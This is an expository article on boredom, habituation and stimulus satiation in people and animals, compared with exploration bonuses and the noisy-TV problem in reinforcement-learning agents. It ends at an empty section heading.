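# Boredom and the satiation of curiosity, compared with exploration bonuses in artificial agents

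## What boredom, satiation and exploration bonuses are

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to engage the mind and failing to do so. People feel it in waiting rooms and during repetitive work, and other animals at least lose interest in things they have encountered many times. In machine learning, an exploration bonus is a reward that an artificial agent generates for itself, on top of any reward from its task, so that it will try unfamiliar actions and visit unfamiliar places. The two can seem alike because turning away from the familiar, as a bored animal does, can lead to the same exploration as being rewarded for seeking the unfamiliar. They are least alike when what the animal or agent encounters remains unpredictable.

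A thought experiment places a person, a rat and a learning agent, in turn, in front of a screen of static, where every pixel turns black or white at random many times a second. The agent's bonus equals the error in its forecast of the next frame.

The person will probably watch for a short while and then look for something else to do, because no frame helps predict the next. *Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024), a review of research on both states, lists highly random surroundings among the causes of boredom, alongside monotonous ones. But losing interest in randomness is only a tendency. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people chose among four guessing games, one of which had no rule to learn. Those who could play as they liked chose the random game in 23% of their trials, about the share expected if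 they had no preference, while those asked to learn as much as possible chose it in 37%. Perhaps, after a run of wrong guesses, people find it difficult to tell a hard rule from no rule.

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found more persistent exploration. Their participants moved through a network of images in search of cash prizes, and many kept going back to a region where most moves led to a random image. Those who had found only the smallest prize searched just as long in the fifth round as in the second. They had a reason to keep searching because bigger prizes existed, but some participants who had already found the top prize also spent time in the region. A region of distinct pictures that might lead to money is very different from television static, so the simple expectation about the person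 may well still hold, though these results make it less certain.

It is hard to predict whether the rat would first approach the static or avoid it. Sheldon (1969) noted that many laboratory studies pointed to approach as the usual response to a new stimulus, while many field studies pointed to avoidance. After its first response, the rat should lose interest. In an experiment described in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats could switch on a light at the front of the test chamber, and they did so less and less as the session went on. The stimulus was a plain light, so applying the result to static is an inference. The rat also wouldn't need to work out that the pixels are random to lose interest, because it may see a flickering grey patch much like the one it saw a minute earlier.

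An agent rewarded for prediction error should keep watching static. As *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains, its model's error is highest while it watches and never falls, so the bonus keeps coming. Researchers call such a source a noisy TV. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, described an agent rewarded instead for the *improvement* of its model. That agent would turn away from the static, and also from a permanently dark room, because neither allows further progress. Schmidhuber calls both boring, meaning that they no longer provide reward, and the term doesn't imply that the agent finds them unpleasant.

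### Reward, prediction and the bonus

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making good sequences of decisions, usually by trial and error. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes an agent, the system that acts, interacting with an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps its situation to an action. The environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given situation, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The designer chooses the function that produces this number, and the word "reward" doesn't imply that the agent feels pleasure.

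Often the score is nearly silent. A maze might pay 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and an agent that has never stumbled on the exit has nothing to learn from. Exploration bonuses are one remedy for this. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form, which in plain labels is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \eta_t \, r_t^{\text{bonus}}$$

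where $t$ is the time step and $\eta_t$ is a weight that fixes how much the bonus counts against the task. A novelty bonus is larger the less often the agent has seen a state. A prediction-error bonus needs a predictive model, a learned function that takes the present state and the chosen action and produces a forecast of what comes next. The prediction error is the distance between that forecast and the observation that actually arrives, and the agent collects more bonus the larger the distance.

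Suppose reaching the maze's exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, the bonus has a weight of 0.01, and the static produces a bonus of 1 at every step. Watching the static for a run of 1,000 steps gives a total of 10, while leaving the maze gives 1 plus any small bonuses the agent collects on the way. An agent that keeps watching is therefore correctly maximising the total its designer specified. Caron and colleagues make the general point that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

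The designer can also shrink the weight $\eta_t$ over time. Once it reaches zero, the bonus no longer draws the agent to the static. But because the schedule depends on elapsed time, it also removes the bonus for everything else, including places the agent doesn't yet understand.

### What more data can remove and what it cannot

Suppose an agent does not know that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Its estimate of this bias will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points after 100 tosses and about half a point after 10,000. Uncertainty that shrinks with more data in this way is called reducible, or epistemic. Even an agent that knows the exact bias can do no better than bet on heads every time, and it will lose 30% of its bets. The uncertainty that remains about each toss is called irreducible, or aleatoric, because more data cannot reduce it.

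Entropy, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of information, puts numbers on the coin. It is the average surprise of a source's messages, in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. In Seiler and Dan's example, a message that repeats one letter twenty times has low entropy, while a message of twenty different letters has high entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, the 70% coin about 0.88 bits, and a two-headed coin 0 bits.

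An agent with a mistaken model $q$ is more surprised than it needs to be. Its average surprise splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth and is zero when the two match. If the agent starts out expecting heads half the time, its average surprise is 1 bit per toss, of which 0.88 comes from the coin and 0.12 from the agent's ignorance. Learning can remove the 0.12 but not the 0.88, which is the noise floor, the average prediction error that remains once the agent has learned everything learnable about the source. Murphy uses this step to explain the noisy TV by noting that if the reward is surprise, an agent with a perfect model still keeps receiving an average reward equal to the source's entropy.

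What the agent can get *out* of the coin is a separate quantity. Information yield is how much an agent's predictions improve per unit of time spent with a source. If $E(t)$ is the average prediction error at time $t$, the yield over an interval $\Delta t$ is

$$\frac{E(t) - E(t+\Delta t)}{\Delta t}$$

For the coin, nearly all of the improvement comes early. After 100 tosses, the agent can typically gain less than a hundredth of a bit per toss, so the yield is close to zero even though the entropy has not changed. In the extreme case of static, a screen of 100 by 100 random black and white pixels has an entropy of 10,000 bits per frame, but the yield is zero for an agent that already gives each pixel even odds. A dark screen has zero entropy and also zero yield. Schmidhuber can therefore put the dark room and the white noise in the same class.

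Seiler and Dan stress that the information a person receives is limited both by the variability of the message and by the person's ability to decode it. A radio play in Finnish is full of structure, but a listener who knows no Finnish gets almost nothing from it. A source can therefore be unlearnable for a particular agent without being random. A source with no pattern and one whose pattern the agent hasn't found yet look the same to the agent, because both produce high error and no progress. More time with the source helps to separate them, but whenever an agent gives up, it may have done so too soon.

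People seem to track something like yield. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* let participants move freely among environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences, and found that they were more likely to stay where their learning progress was higher. Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time, and some artificial agents receive it as a reward in place of the error itself. Ten and colleagues also needed a learning-progress term to fit their participants' choices best. Yet those same participants, when told to learn, spent more than a third of their trials on the random game, so people who are sensitive to progress evidently do not always detect noise reliably.

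### Fatigue, habituation, satiation and boredom

An animal may stop responding to something for different reasons. In fatigue, a muscle tires or a sense organ loses sensitivity. Habituation is the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus when fatigue is not the cause. Stimulus satiation is a temporary loss of interest in one stimulus after exposure to it. Boredom, as defined above, is a feeling, and it need not concern any one stimulus, since a person can be bored with everything in the room.

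Of these, fatigue and habituation are the easiest to confuse by eye. The standard definition of habituation, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, explicitly excludes fatigue. Fruit flies jump at an odour, but jump less as it recurs. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, shaking the flies violently restored the jump, so their muscles were not exhausted. In the rat experiment, responding rose again when the experimenters moved the light to the rear of the chamber, so neither tired limbs nor less sensitive eyes explained the earlier fall.

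On its second run through a T-shaped maze with no food in either arm, a rat typically enters the arm it skipped on the first (Douglas, 1966). Psychologists call this spontaneous alternation, and *Stimulus satiation* (1953) attributed it to the effect in its title, a temporary loss of interest in the arm the rat has just explored. Satiation of the drive would instead reduce the rat's wish for new stimulation of any kind, and the alternating rat shows no sign of that.

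Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will relieve, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish. Theories of boredom differ over what causes it, but on this account a bored person wants more input, from nearly any source.

### Three jobs for an off-switch

Is boredom, then, an off-switch that curiosity bonuses lack? The answer depends on what the switch has to turn off.

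Boredom might end engagement with a single exhausted stimulus, as when someone finishes a crossword and puts it down. Many exploration bonuses already have this effect. A novelty bonus shrinks as visits to a state increase, and a prediction-error bonus shrinks as the model improves, provided the surroundings are predictable.

A harder job is to end engagement with an unlearnable source, such as the static, or the Finnish radio play for a listener with no way to learn Finnish. The prediction-error bonus fails to do this, but not all exploration bonuses do. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, the reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, converge to zero once the agent is certain enough.

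The switch might instead end exploration altogether, so that the agent stops seeking anything new. Boredom seems unlikely to do this, because a bored creature leaves one thing to find another. A bonus that fades wherever learning is complete could do it, but only in a world small enough to learn completely. If the world keeps producing new things the agent can learn, the bonus would keep it exploring indefinitely.

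Evidence for one of these jobs is not evidence for the others. The rats that gave up on a familiar light are evidence about exhausted stimuli, but not about static. The random guessing game tested unlearnable sources, with mixed results. It could not test what ends exploration, because every participant had to complete 250 trials of something. In the cash-prize experiment, people could stop searching and return to a prize they knew, and those who had found a larger prize searched less. However, Modirshanechi and colleagues had assigned the prizes at random, so the difference came from how much better a prize people could still hope to find, and boredom need not have played any part.

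## How animals lose interest in a familiar stimulus

Spontaneous alternation, the rat's tendency to switch arms in a T-maze that contains no food, is one of the simplest cases of an animal losing interest in something familiar. *In-depth behavioral characterization of a rat model of Schaaf-Yang syndrome* describes a procedure in which a door shuts the rat in its chosen arm for 30 seconds before the experimenter returns it to the start to choose again.

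Rats tend to switch arms from one run of a maze to the next, but less so as the time between runs increases. Wells (1956), in a doctoral thesis on alternation, gives rates that Heathers had measured earlier in rats running several times in succession. The rats switched 85.6% of the time when runs were 15 seconds apart, 65.6% when they were two minutes apart, and 50.3% when they were 15 minutes apart. Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50%.

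### Tired of the turn, or tired of the arm

The psychologist Clark Hull held that every response leaves a temporary reluctance to repeat it, which he called reactive inhibition. A rat that has just turned left, for example, would be slightly reluctant to turn left again. Reactive inhibition grows with the effort of the response and fades with rest. Solomon (1948) notes that Hull thought it closely related to fatigue.

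Murray Glanzer, in *Stimulus satiation*, attributed the loss of interest to what the rat had perceived. In his account, every moment spent perceiving an object adds to the rat's satiation with that object and similar ones, and time away from it partly reverses this. A rat that has just been in the left arm of a maze would therefore be slightly satiated with that arm.

Heathers's figures don't distinguish between these accounts, because both Hull and Glanzer expected the effect to fade with time. Varying the effort looked like a better test. When Solomon tilted the arms of a maze upward by 16 degrees, alternation rose from 74% to 90%, as Hull's theory predicts. But strapping weights to the rats' backs did not raise alternation. Nor did it change when Dennis lengthened the last stretch of his maze from nothing to 38 feet. Perhaps the slope mattered because it made the arms feel more distinct.

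Glanzer used a plus-shaped maze to distinguish the direction a rat turned from the arm it entered. If the ends are labelled north, south, east and west, the rat could choose only between east and west.

1. On its first run, the rat starts from the south. It heads north, turns left and ends up in the west arm.
2. The experimenter then starts it from the north. It is now heading south, so a left turn leads to the east arm and a right turn leads back to the west arm.
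3. A rat that is tired of turning left will turn right and enter the west arm again. A rat that is tired of the west arm will repeat its left turn and enter the east arm.

Glanzer ran 26 rats for eight days, and on half of those days he started the second run from the opposite end of the maze. From there, the rats avoided the arm they had just visited, even though this meant repeating their last turn. Estes and Schoeffler later built a maze in which a rat could reach the new arm only by repeating its last turn. After ten forced runs, every rat went to the new arm.

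The results were less clear when Walker and his coworkers used a plus-shaped maze. Half of their rats switched turns and half switched arms. Chance would produce the same split, so the two tendencies may have cancelled out, or neither may have been at work. With tilted arms, their rats switched arms, as Glanzer's had. The group then rotated the maze between runs to separate the effect of an arm's interior from that of its location in the room. The interior had the most influence, followed by the location. According to Wells, the turn had no effect in either direction.

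Glanzer also made rats wait ten minutes between runs in the arm they had chosen, in the start box or at the junction. The rats alternated most after waiting in the chosen arm. Hull's theory does not explain this difference, because the turn and the elapsed time were the same in each case. However, exposure alone may not be enough to make rats avoid a stimulus. Walker placed rats directly in a goal box for 45 seconds, without letting them run there, and they did not tend to avoid its colour afterwards.

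Later work suggested that the stimulus was not mainly what the rat saw. Douglas proposed that rats have a sense of relative direction, with its receptors in the inner ear. In *Maze orientation, visual and vestibular cues in two-maze spontaneous alternation of rats*, Potegal, Day and Abraham had rats make their first turn in one maze and their second in another. Blinding the rats didn't reduce alternation, but cutting the nerves from the balance organs of the inner ear reduced it severely, for up to a year. Satiation with a particular arm can't fully explain the alternation, because the rats had not just visited either arm of the second maze. The results also don't support Hull's fatigue explanation, since a turn should be just as tiring for a rat that can't sense it properly.

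*Spontaneous alternation behavior in animals*, a literature review, concludes that vertebrates rely mainly on direction and odour cues, while invertebrates rely mainly on body turns. Turns may therefore explain alternation better in woodlice than in rats.

### When the arm itself changes

If a rat avoids one arm of a maze because it has lost interest in it, the other arm need not be attractive. Wells describes two experiments that tested this by letting rats see the arms through glass doors before they could enter.

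Kivy, Earl and Walker showed rats two maze arms of the same colour, for example black. They then made one arm white and removed the doors, and the rats tended to run to the white arm. Satiation easily explains this, because the rats had seen a lot of black and no white, but so does an attraction to change.

William Dember changed the design so that the explanations predicted different results. His rats first saw one black arm and one white arm. He then made both arms the same colour, say black, and opened the doors. Any satiation with black now applied equally to both arms, so a rat that was merely tired of colours should have chosen at random. Instead, the rats preferred the arm that had changed from white to black, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* reported a similar preference,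 with 13 of 15 rats entering a changed arm on the first test.

To make that choice, a rat has to compare what is in each arm with what was there before. Satiation could still explain the choice if the rat was tired of black on the left but not of black on the right. But satiation with the old arrangement would then be very hard to distinguish from attraction to a new one. *Spontaneous alternation behavior in animals* concludes that seeking stimulus change is the most convincing explanation of why animals alternate.

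### A worked example of build-up and recovery

Glanzer's idea that satiation grows with exposure and shrinks with absence is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a rat's satiation with an arm grows by one unit for every 15 seconds it spends there, and then halves for every 75 seconds it spends away. After a visit of $T$ seconds and an absence of $t$ seconds, the satiation left is

$$S = \frac{T}{15} \times 2^{-t/75}$$

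Suppose also that the other arm is fresh, with no satiation, and that the chance of switching to it is

$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

This gives 50% when no satiation is left and approaches 100% when there is a lot. A 30-second visit leaves the rat with 2 units, which then fade:

| Time between runs | Satiation left | Chance of switching | Heathers's rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1.74 | 85% | 85.6% |
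| 1 minute | 1.15 | 76% | – |
| 2 minutes | 0.66 | 66% | 65.6% |
| 15 minutes | 0.0005 | 50% | 50.3% |

The close match is not evidence for the theory, because the growth rate and the halving time were hand-picked to fit. Hull's reactive inhibition would give the same table with the same numbers. But the example shows how a longer exposure can offset a longer delay. A rat that stays for a full minute starts with 4 units and still has a 79% chance of switching two minutes later, compared with 58% for a rat that stays for only 15 seconds. Some robots use an equation with the same build-up and recovery.

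The example fails over longer periods. Zeaman and House forced rats down one arm many times before giving them a free choice. All of the rats switched arms when given the choice immediately, compared with 71% after 12 hours and 51% after 24 hours. With a halving time of 75 seconds, practically nothing of the effect would remain after 12 hours, however long the visit. Either the decay slows over time or there is a second, longer-lasting process.

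Leckart (1963), in *Satiation Learning*, found evidence of a longer-lasting effect. He forced rats down one arm between 0 and 20 times, once a day, with food at the end of every run. He then gave them ten free choices, also a day apart, and kept the food on the familiar side. Rats with 6, 12 or 20 forced runs preferred the side without food. This preference was most persistent after 6 runs, and Leckart thought that with more runs the food's growing attraction had begun to offset it. Since ordinary alternation is gone after a day, he concluded that the rats had learned to avoid the familiar side.

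A learned avoidance can persist after its cause is gone, though. Wells trained one group of rats to run down the right arm twice as often as the left, once a day, and on free trials they came to prefer the left. She then reversed the schedule for 33 days, making the left arm more familiar, but the rats still went left on 75% to 100% of the test runs. Their preference for the less familiar arm had become a fixed habit of going left, regardless of which arm was more familiar.

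### Telling habituation from fatigue

Researchers identify habituation by a set of features based on a list by Thompson and Spencer. Some of these features rule out fatigue much better than others.

Spontaneous recovery, the return of the response after a period without the stimulus, is a standard feature of habituation. It doesn't rule out fatigue, because tired muscles also recover with rest. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* notes that after several rounds of decline and recovery, the response drops faster or further than it did at first. This is better evidence against fatigue, because the animal must have retained something from the earlier rounds.

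Stimulus specificity means that the response stays strong for a different stimulus. In *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)*, spiders approached other spiders less closely as they repeatedly met the same individuals. When the experimenters introduced a stranger to each spider at the end of the third session, the spiders moved closer again, which exhausted spiders would not have done. Specificity is weaker evidence against sensory adaptation than against exhaustion, since an eye can lose sensitivity to one colour and remain sensitive to the rest.

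Dishabituation is the return of the response to the *old* stimulus after the animal has met a new and usually strong one. Shaking the fruit flies in the previous section had this effect. It helps to exclude a dulled sense organ as well as tired muscles, since a jolt should restore neither. The restoring effect itself weakens if the experimenter keeps repeating the jolt, according to *Learning in Plants*. (The spider study uses "dishabituation" for the response to a stranger, which most researchers would call specificity.)

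Intensity and timing also help distinguish habituation from fatigue. Animals habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, whereas strong stimuli should cause more fatigue. Frequent stimulation makes the response fall faster but also, as *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* notes, recover faster. Fatigue would more likely lead to slow recovery after hard, unbroken work.

Mathematical models can reproduce many of these features, but the match is not always informative. In the model in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, for example, the response to a new stimulus grows with its distance from the familiar one, but the paper acknowledges that this follows almost directly from one of the model's assumptions.

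### Memory, with or without a rule

Many laboratories now use the T-maze to test memory, because a rat that can't remember which arm it visited has no basis for choosing the other one. The rat study quoted at the start of this section, for example, used alternation to assess spatial working memory.

Researchers disagree about what kind of memory this alternation requires. Sanderson and Bannerman (2010), in *The role of habituation in hippocampus-dependent spatial working memory tasks*, trace the working-memory account to David Olton and his colleagues in the 1970s. On that account, the rat keeps the last arm actively in mind, applies a rule such as "go to the other one", and discards the information after the trial. But rodents often choose correctly more than 80% of the time at the very start of testing, before they could have learned a rule, and they alternate even without a reward. Sanderson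 and Bannerman argue instead that alternation is short-term habituation. Being in an arm reduces the attention the animal pays to it for a while, so the animal goes to the other arm. This still requires a memory trace of where the animal has been, but the animal doesn't have to keep that trace actively in mind or apply a rule to it.

Their main evidence comes from mice that lack GluA1, a component of a receptor that neurons use to signal to one another. These mice alternated only as often as they would by chance, yet they learned which three arms of a six-arm maze held food about as fast as normal mice did, so they could tell places apart and remember them.

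The experimenters then gave mice five two-minute periods in part of a Y-shaped maze before opening an arm the mice had never entered. When the periods were a minute apart, normal mice strongly preferred the new arm and the mutants did not. When they were a day apart, the mutants showed a stronger preference than the normal mice, so they were not simply indifferent to novelty. The results are also hard to explain with a single memory that fades over time, because removing one component weakened the short-term effect and strengthened the long-term one.

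Sanderson and Bannerman explain the pattern with a theory by Allan Wagner. A stimulus first puts its memory trace into a highly active state, which produces a strong response. The trace then moves into a weaker state and can't become highly active again until it has faded from that state. Short-term habituation occurs when the stimulus is repeated before then and gets less response. Long-term habituation depends on the animal linking the stimulus with a place. The place alone can then put the trace into the weaker state, even days later. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence of animals habituating to a stimulus only in the surroundings where they met it, which fits this part of the theory.

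Wagner's distinction might also explain why the rats still avoided a familiar arm 12 or 24 hours later. This is speculative, since normal mice showed little preference for the new arm after five periods a day apart. But Sanderson and Bannerman report that more training strengthens the long-term effect, and Zeaman and House's rats had made many forced runs.

### Monkeys at the window

Robert Butler and Harry Harlow kept monkeys in closed boxes where the only reward for work was a look out of a window, and the monkeys worked for hours. It is not obvious why an animal that tires of a maze arm within half a minute wouldn't also tire of a window.

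Part of the answer may be that people and other animals move about behind a window, so each look can show something different. But even very dull surroundings keep some interest. *Seeking motivation and reward* (Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto, 2022) describes rats that spent 30 minutes a day in a small, plain chamber. The rats explored it less over the first several days, but their interest revived between sessions, and they kept exploring the chamber at the start of each one.

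Researchers also debated whether the view attracts the monkey or being in the box drives it to look. Montgomery, who studied exploration in the 1950s, proposed that a novel stimulus evokes an exploratory drive, which weakens with exposure and recovers when the stimulus is absent. But a drive that starts when the animal meets something new can't explain why a monkey works to see something it hasn't seen yet. The alternative is a drive that builds up in monotonous surroundings and that almost any change will relieve, much like the account of boredom as hunger in the previous section. Harry Fowler, who took up this debate in the 1960s, combined the two ideas, proposing that monotony drives an animal to explore and the expectation of something new attracts it.

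If monotony drives an animal to look through a window, the animal should try harder the longer it has been in dull surroundings, and the view should matter little. If novelty attracts it, the view should matter a great deal. Dember's experiment suggests that novelty attracts animals, because both arms offered an equally good way out of the stem and the rats still chose the one that had changed.

An animal's attraction to a new stimulus also depends on the animal's state. Sheldon (1969), in *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, gave rats a choice between a familiar stimulus and a new one. In a strange environment they preferred the familiar stimulus, and once they were used to the environment they preferred the new one. When she added more novelty, their preference tended to move back towards the familiar. An object's novelty alone therefore doesn't explain whether it attracts a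 rat, because the attraction also depends on how much novelty the rat is already dealing with.

Montgomery's tests leave some doubt about whether an internal drive pushes animals to explore. Rats kept in cages too small for exercise later explored no more than rats with free use of a running wheel, so exploration is not just pent-up activity. But a wheel offers very little to look at, so both groups may have been equally deprived of new sights. He also found that hungry or thirsty rats explored less, so a strong need of another kind can suppress exploration even when the surroundings are no more familiar.

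Whatever its source, the wish for a change of stimulus seems to outlast satiation with a particular stimulus. Estes and Schoeffler forced rats down one arm of a maze ten times and then gave them ten free runs. By the third free run, the rats had stopped avoiding that arm, but they still switched between the arms about 65% of the time.

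## Boredom as an unpleasant state and as a lasting trait

A rat that switches maze arms has lost interest in the arm it just left, but its choices don't show whether losing interest feels bad. People can describe the feeling, so most research on boredom as an unpleasant experience uses human participants. State boredom is a passing episode, such as an hour in a dull lecture. Boredom proneness, or trait boredom, is a lasting tendency to become bored often or intensely.

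In *The Unengaged Mind* (2012), the psychologist John Eastwood and his colleagues defined boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". They then restated the definition in terms of attention, with three conditions:

1. The person can't engage attention with the information that a satisfying activity requires. This information can be external, such as a book, or internal, such as a train of thought.
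2. The person is focused on this failure.
3. The person attributes the unpleasant feeling to the surroundings.

### Four hard cases

A soldier on night watch who has to look for hours at a field where nothing happens may do it well and still be bored. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023) make this point in *In search of boredom* about military drone operators, who report boredom even though their work demands sustained attention. The definition covers the soldier only because of the word "satisfying", since he is paying attention but gets no satisfaction from what he is watching. How the definition applies therefore depends on what makes an activity satisfying, and the main theories of boredom differ on this.

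By this definition, a listless patient who lies in bed all day and wants nothing isn't bored, because she has no unmet wish to engage in anything. Some earlier writers would have called her bored. Goldberg's master's thesis contrasts boredom as frustrated wanting with boredom as indifference, which Heidegger called profound boredom. Danckert once divided boredom into agitated and apathetic kinds, but he and Elpidorou now treat apathy as a separate condition. The patient would be closer to boredom if her lack of interest bothered her. *Same Same but Different* (Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli, 2022) borrows Tolstoy's phrase "desire for desires" for someone who wants to want something. That person is bored, even if she can't name anything she would like to do.

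Low stimulation is not enough for boredom. A contented person idling on a beach does as little as the patient, and he isn't bored either, because he doesn't want to do more.

A tired student is the hardest case for the definition. *Attention Drifting in and out* (Tam, van Tilburg and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who wants to excel in an approaching exam but can't concentrate after hours of revision. She meets the first condition and probably the second, but she fails the third if she blames her own tiredness rather than the textbook. Tam and colleagues still count her as someone who could be bored, which seems right, since people can be bored and know that a night's sleep would fix it. The third condition may describe how bored people usually explain their feeling, without being essential to it. It still helps separate boredom from depression. According to Wolff and colleagues, depressed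 people tend to fault themselves for not enjoying things, while bored people fault the situation.

The second condition is also open to question. Wolff and colleagues think boredom could already be affecting a writer who opens a social media feed in the middle of a paragraph before noticing any boredom. Tam and colleagues describe interviews in which some people said they were never bored. These people scored no differently from others on boredom proneness, but they paid less attention to their moods. Perhaps they were often bored without noticing, or perhaps unnoticed boredom shouldn't count as a feeling.

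### Failed attention, missing meaning

Tam and colleagues propose that boredom arises from a gap between how engaged a person's attention is and how engaged the person wants it to be. Attention then moves outwards to something else, inwards to a daydream, or back to the task. If nothing is engaging enough, the process starts again. Early attention theories held that boredom comes from the effort of concentrating, but that can't fully explain it, because people are also bored when they have nothing to concentrate on.

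If boredom depends on attention, it should accompany lapses of attention. Hunter and Eastwood had people take a test of sustained attention in three blocks and rate their boredom before and after each. According to Danckert and Elpidorou, boredom at the start was unrelated to errors early in the test. People who made more errors in the first block were more bored after it, and people who were more bored before a later block made more errors in it. This suggests that lapses and boredom each increase the other, but a third factor, such as growing tiredness, could cause both.

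In another experiment, participants sat with only their thoughts for entertainment, either in an empty room or in one with a half-finished Lego puzzle and other activities they were not allowed to touch. Those who could see the activities reported more boredom. Tam and colleagues explain that the objects raised the level of engagement people wanted, which widened the gap between that level and their actual engagement. Opportunity-cost theory, which holds that boredom reflects what a person is missing by staying put, predicts the same result.

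In Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson's model, people get bored if they can't pay attention to an activity or don't find it meaningful, and either is enough on its own. People sustain attention most easily when a task's demands match their available mental resources. An activity has meaning when it serves one of the person's current goals. A soldier on watch would have "meaningless boredom" if he watched the field closely but thought the watch was pointless, and attentional boredom if he believed in the watch but couldn't keep his mind on it.

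Tam and colleagues argue that a lack of meaning cannot bore someone whose attention is adequately engaged. They think meaning matters because people are less willing to attend to things they find pointless. In one study they cite, students who were given a reason to make an effort in a deliberately uninteresting 20-minute lesson were more engaged than students who were not.

They also question Westgate and Wilson's evidence that attention and meaning are independent. In the pooled studies, "attention" meant how well people focused on their own thoughts, which is closer to mind-wandering than to concentration on a task. In the experiment, making a task less meaningful also made it harder to attend to. This supports the idea that a lack of meaning causes boredom by making it harder to pay attention, though meaning could also affect boredom directly.

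The disagreement is partly about what "engaged" means. Westgate and Wilson call people engaged when their mental resources match the task, while Tam and colleagues call them adequately engaged only when they are as engaged as they want to be. The attentive soldier is engaged in the first sense but perhaps not in the second, so both theories can explain his boredom. To test the theories against each other, researchers would need to measure how engaged people want to be without inferring it from how bored they are. They could then vary the purpose of a task while holding attention constant. Tam and colleagues accept that they would have to change their model if adequately engaged people still reported boredom.

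### Hunger and appetite for information

Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. In their example, a patient in a waiting room idly turns the pages of a magazine, which is more like hunger, and then follows up an intriguing headline out of interest, which is more like appetite.

On this view, boredom depends mostly on how much information a person is receiving now, and little on what the person already knows. Curiosity depends on a gap in what the person knows, so it can arise in almost any surroundings. Boredom is unpleasant, and it makes attention drift and time seem slow, while curiosity is pleasant and focused. Seiler and Dan conclude that a person can't be bored and curious at the same moment, though one state can quickly give way to the other.

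Seiler and Dan report that people's curiosity can rise as they start to fill a gap in their knowledge. Early answers may give them a better idea of what they are missing. Curiosity therefore need not fall steadily with each new piece of information, even if it disappears once the gap is closed.

Tam and colleagues describe a study in which researchers induced boredom by having people copy numbers from a telephone book. Each number is new and legible, so the copyist receives a lot of information in Shannon's sense. But the information yield is close to zero, because one number hardly helps to predict the next. If boredom is a response to low yield, copying the numbers should be boring.

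Researchers have used a video about fish farming to bore people. This is harder to explain, because a viewer could learn plenty from it. Seiler and Dan suggest that a sense of meaning may affect how well people decode what they see or hear, so viewers who don't care about fish may take in very little. That is plausible, but it makes the information a person receives depend on attention and meaning, which the other theories use to explain boredom.

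A contented idler receives little information and isn't bored, just as someone who has recently eaten can go without food and not be hungry. A theory of boredom based on hunger therefore also needs to explain how much information a person wants.

### A set point that can move

Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare mental engagement to body temperature. Homeostasis is the process by which a body corrects departures from a healthy range, as when a person shivers in the cold. Trudel and colleagues propose that people also have a range of mental engagement that suits them, and that boredom, like effort and anxiety, is an unpleasant signal that they have left it. Monotony can take people below the range, and something too difficult or chaotic can take them above it. On this account, someone who is idle but not bored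 is at the bottom of the range, but still within it.

The range depends on the situation and the person's goals. It also changes with experience, which Trudel and colleagues explain by allostasis, a form of regulation that anticipates needs and adjusts its own targets. For example, someone who remembers a tedious train journey may bring a book on the next one to avoid getting bored. But experience can also shift the range in an unhelpful direction.

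Suppose a person rates how engaging she finds seven regular activities from 0 to 10, and gives them 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If levels between 4 and 8 suit her, four of the activities fall within her range. If her range moves up to between 7 and 10, only two do. Her activities are the same, but she is now likely to be bored much more often. If she responds by seeking still more intense stimulation, the range may move up again. Trudel and colleagues think this could be one cause of chronic boredom, along with a range that has become too narrow and difficulty judging how engaged one currently is.

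As support, Trudel and colleagues note that boredom-prone people tend to score higher on sensation seeking. But the same correlation would appear if these people had always needed strong stimulation and their range had never moved. A better test would be to follow people over time and see whether their need for stimulation rises before their boredom does.

The theory is also difficult to test because nobody can yet measure the range directly. If researchers infer from people's boredom that they are outside their range, no result could contradict the theory. Danckert and Elpidorou, who proposed an earlier version, suggest testing it by changing how much engagement people want or expect before giving them tasks that vary in repetitiveness. The same task should then bore people more when they start with higher expectations.

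Wolff and colleagues argue that people are bored when everything is going just as expected, so that their reward prediction error is close to zero. This error is the difference between how rewarding an experience is and how rewarding the person expected it to be. Trudel and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for chronically bored people, who may have large errors because they expect more reward than their activities can provide. Wolff and colleagues would expect frustration in that case.

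The conflict may come from using "expectation" for both a forecast and a standard. An office worker can correctly forecast a dull afternoon and still want a better one. Her prediction error is close to zero, but the gap between what she wants and what she gets is large. If boredom depends on that gap, it could involve both accurate forecasts and unrealistic standards.

### Is boredom sleepy or restless?

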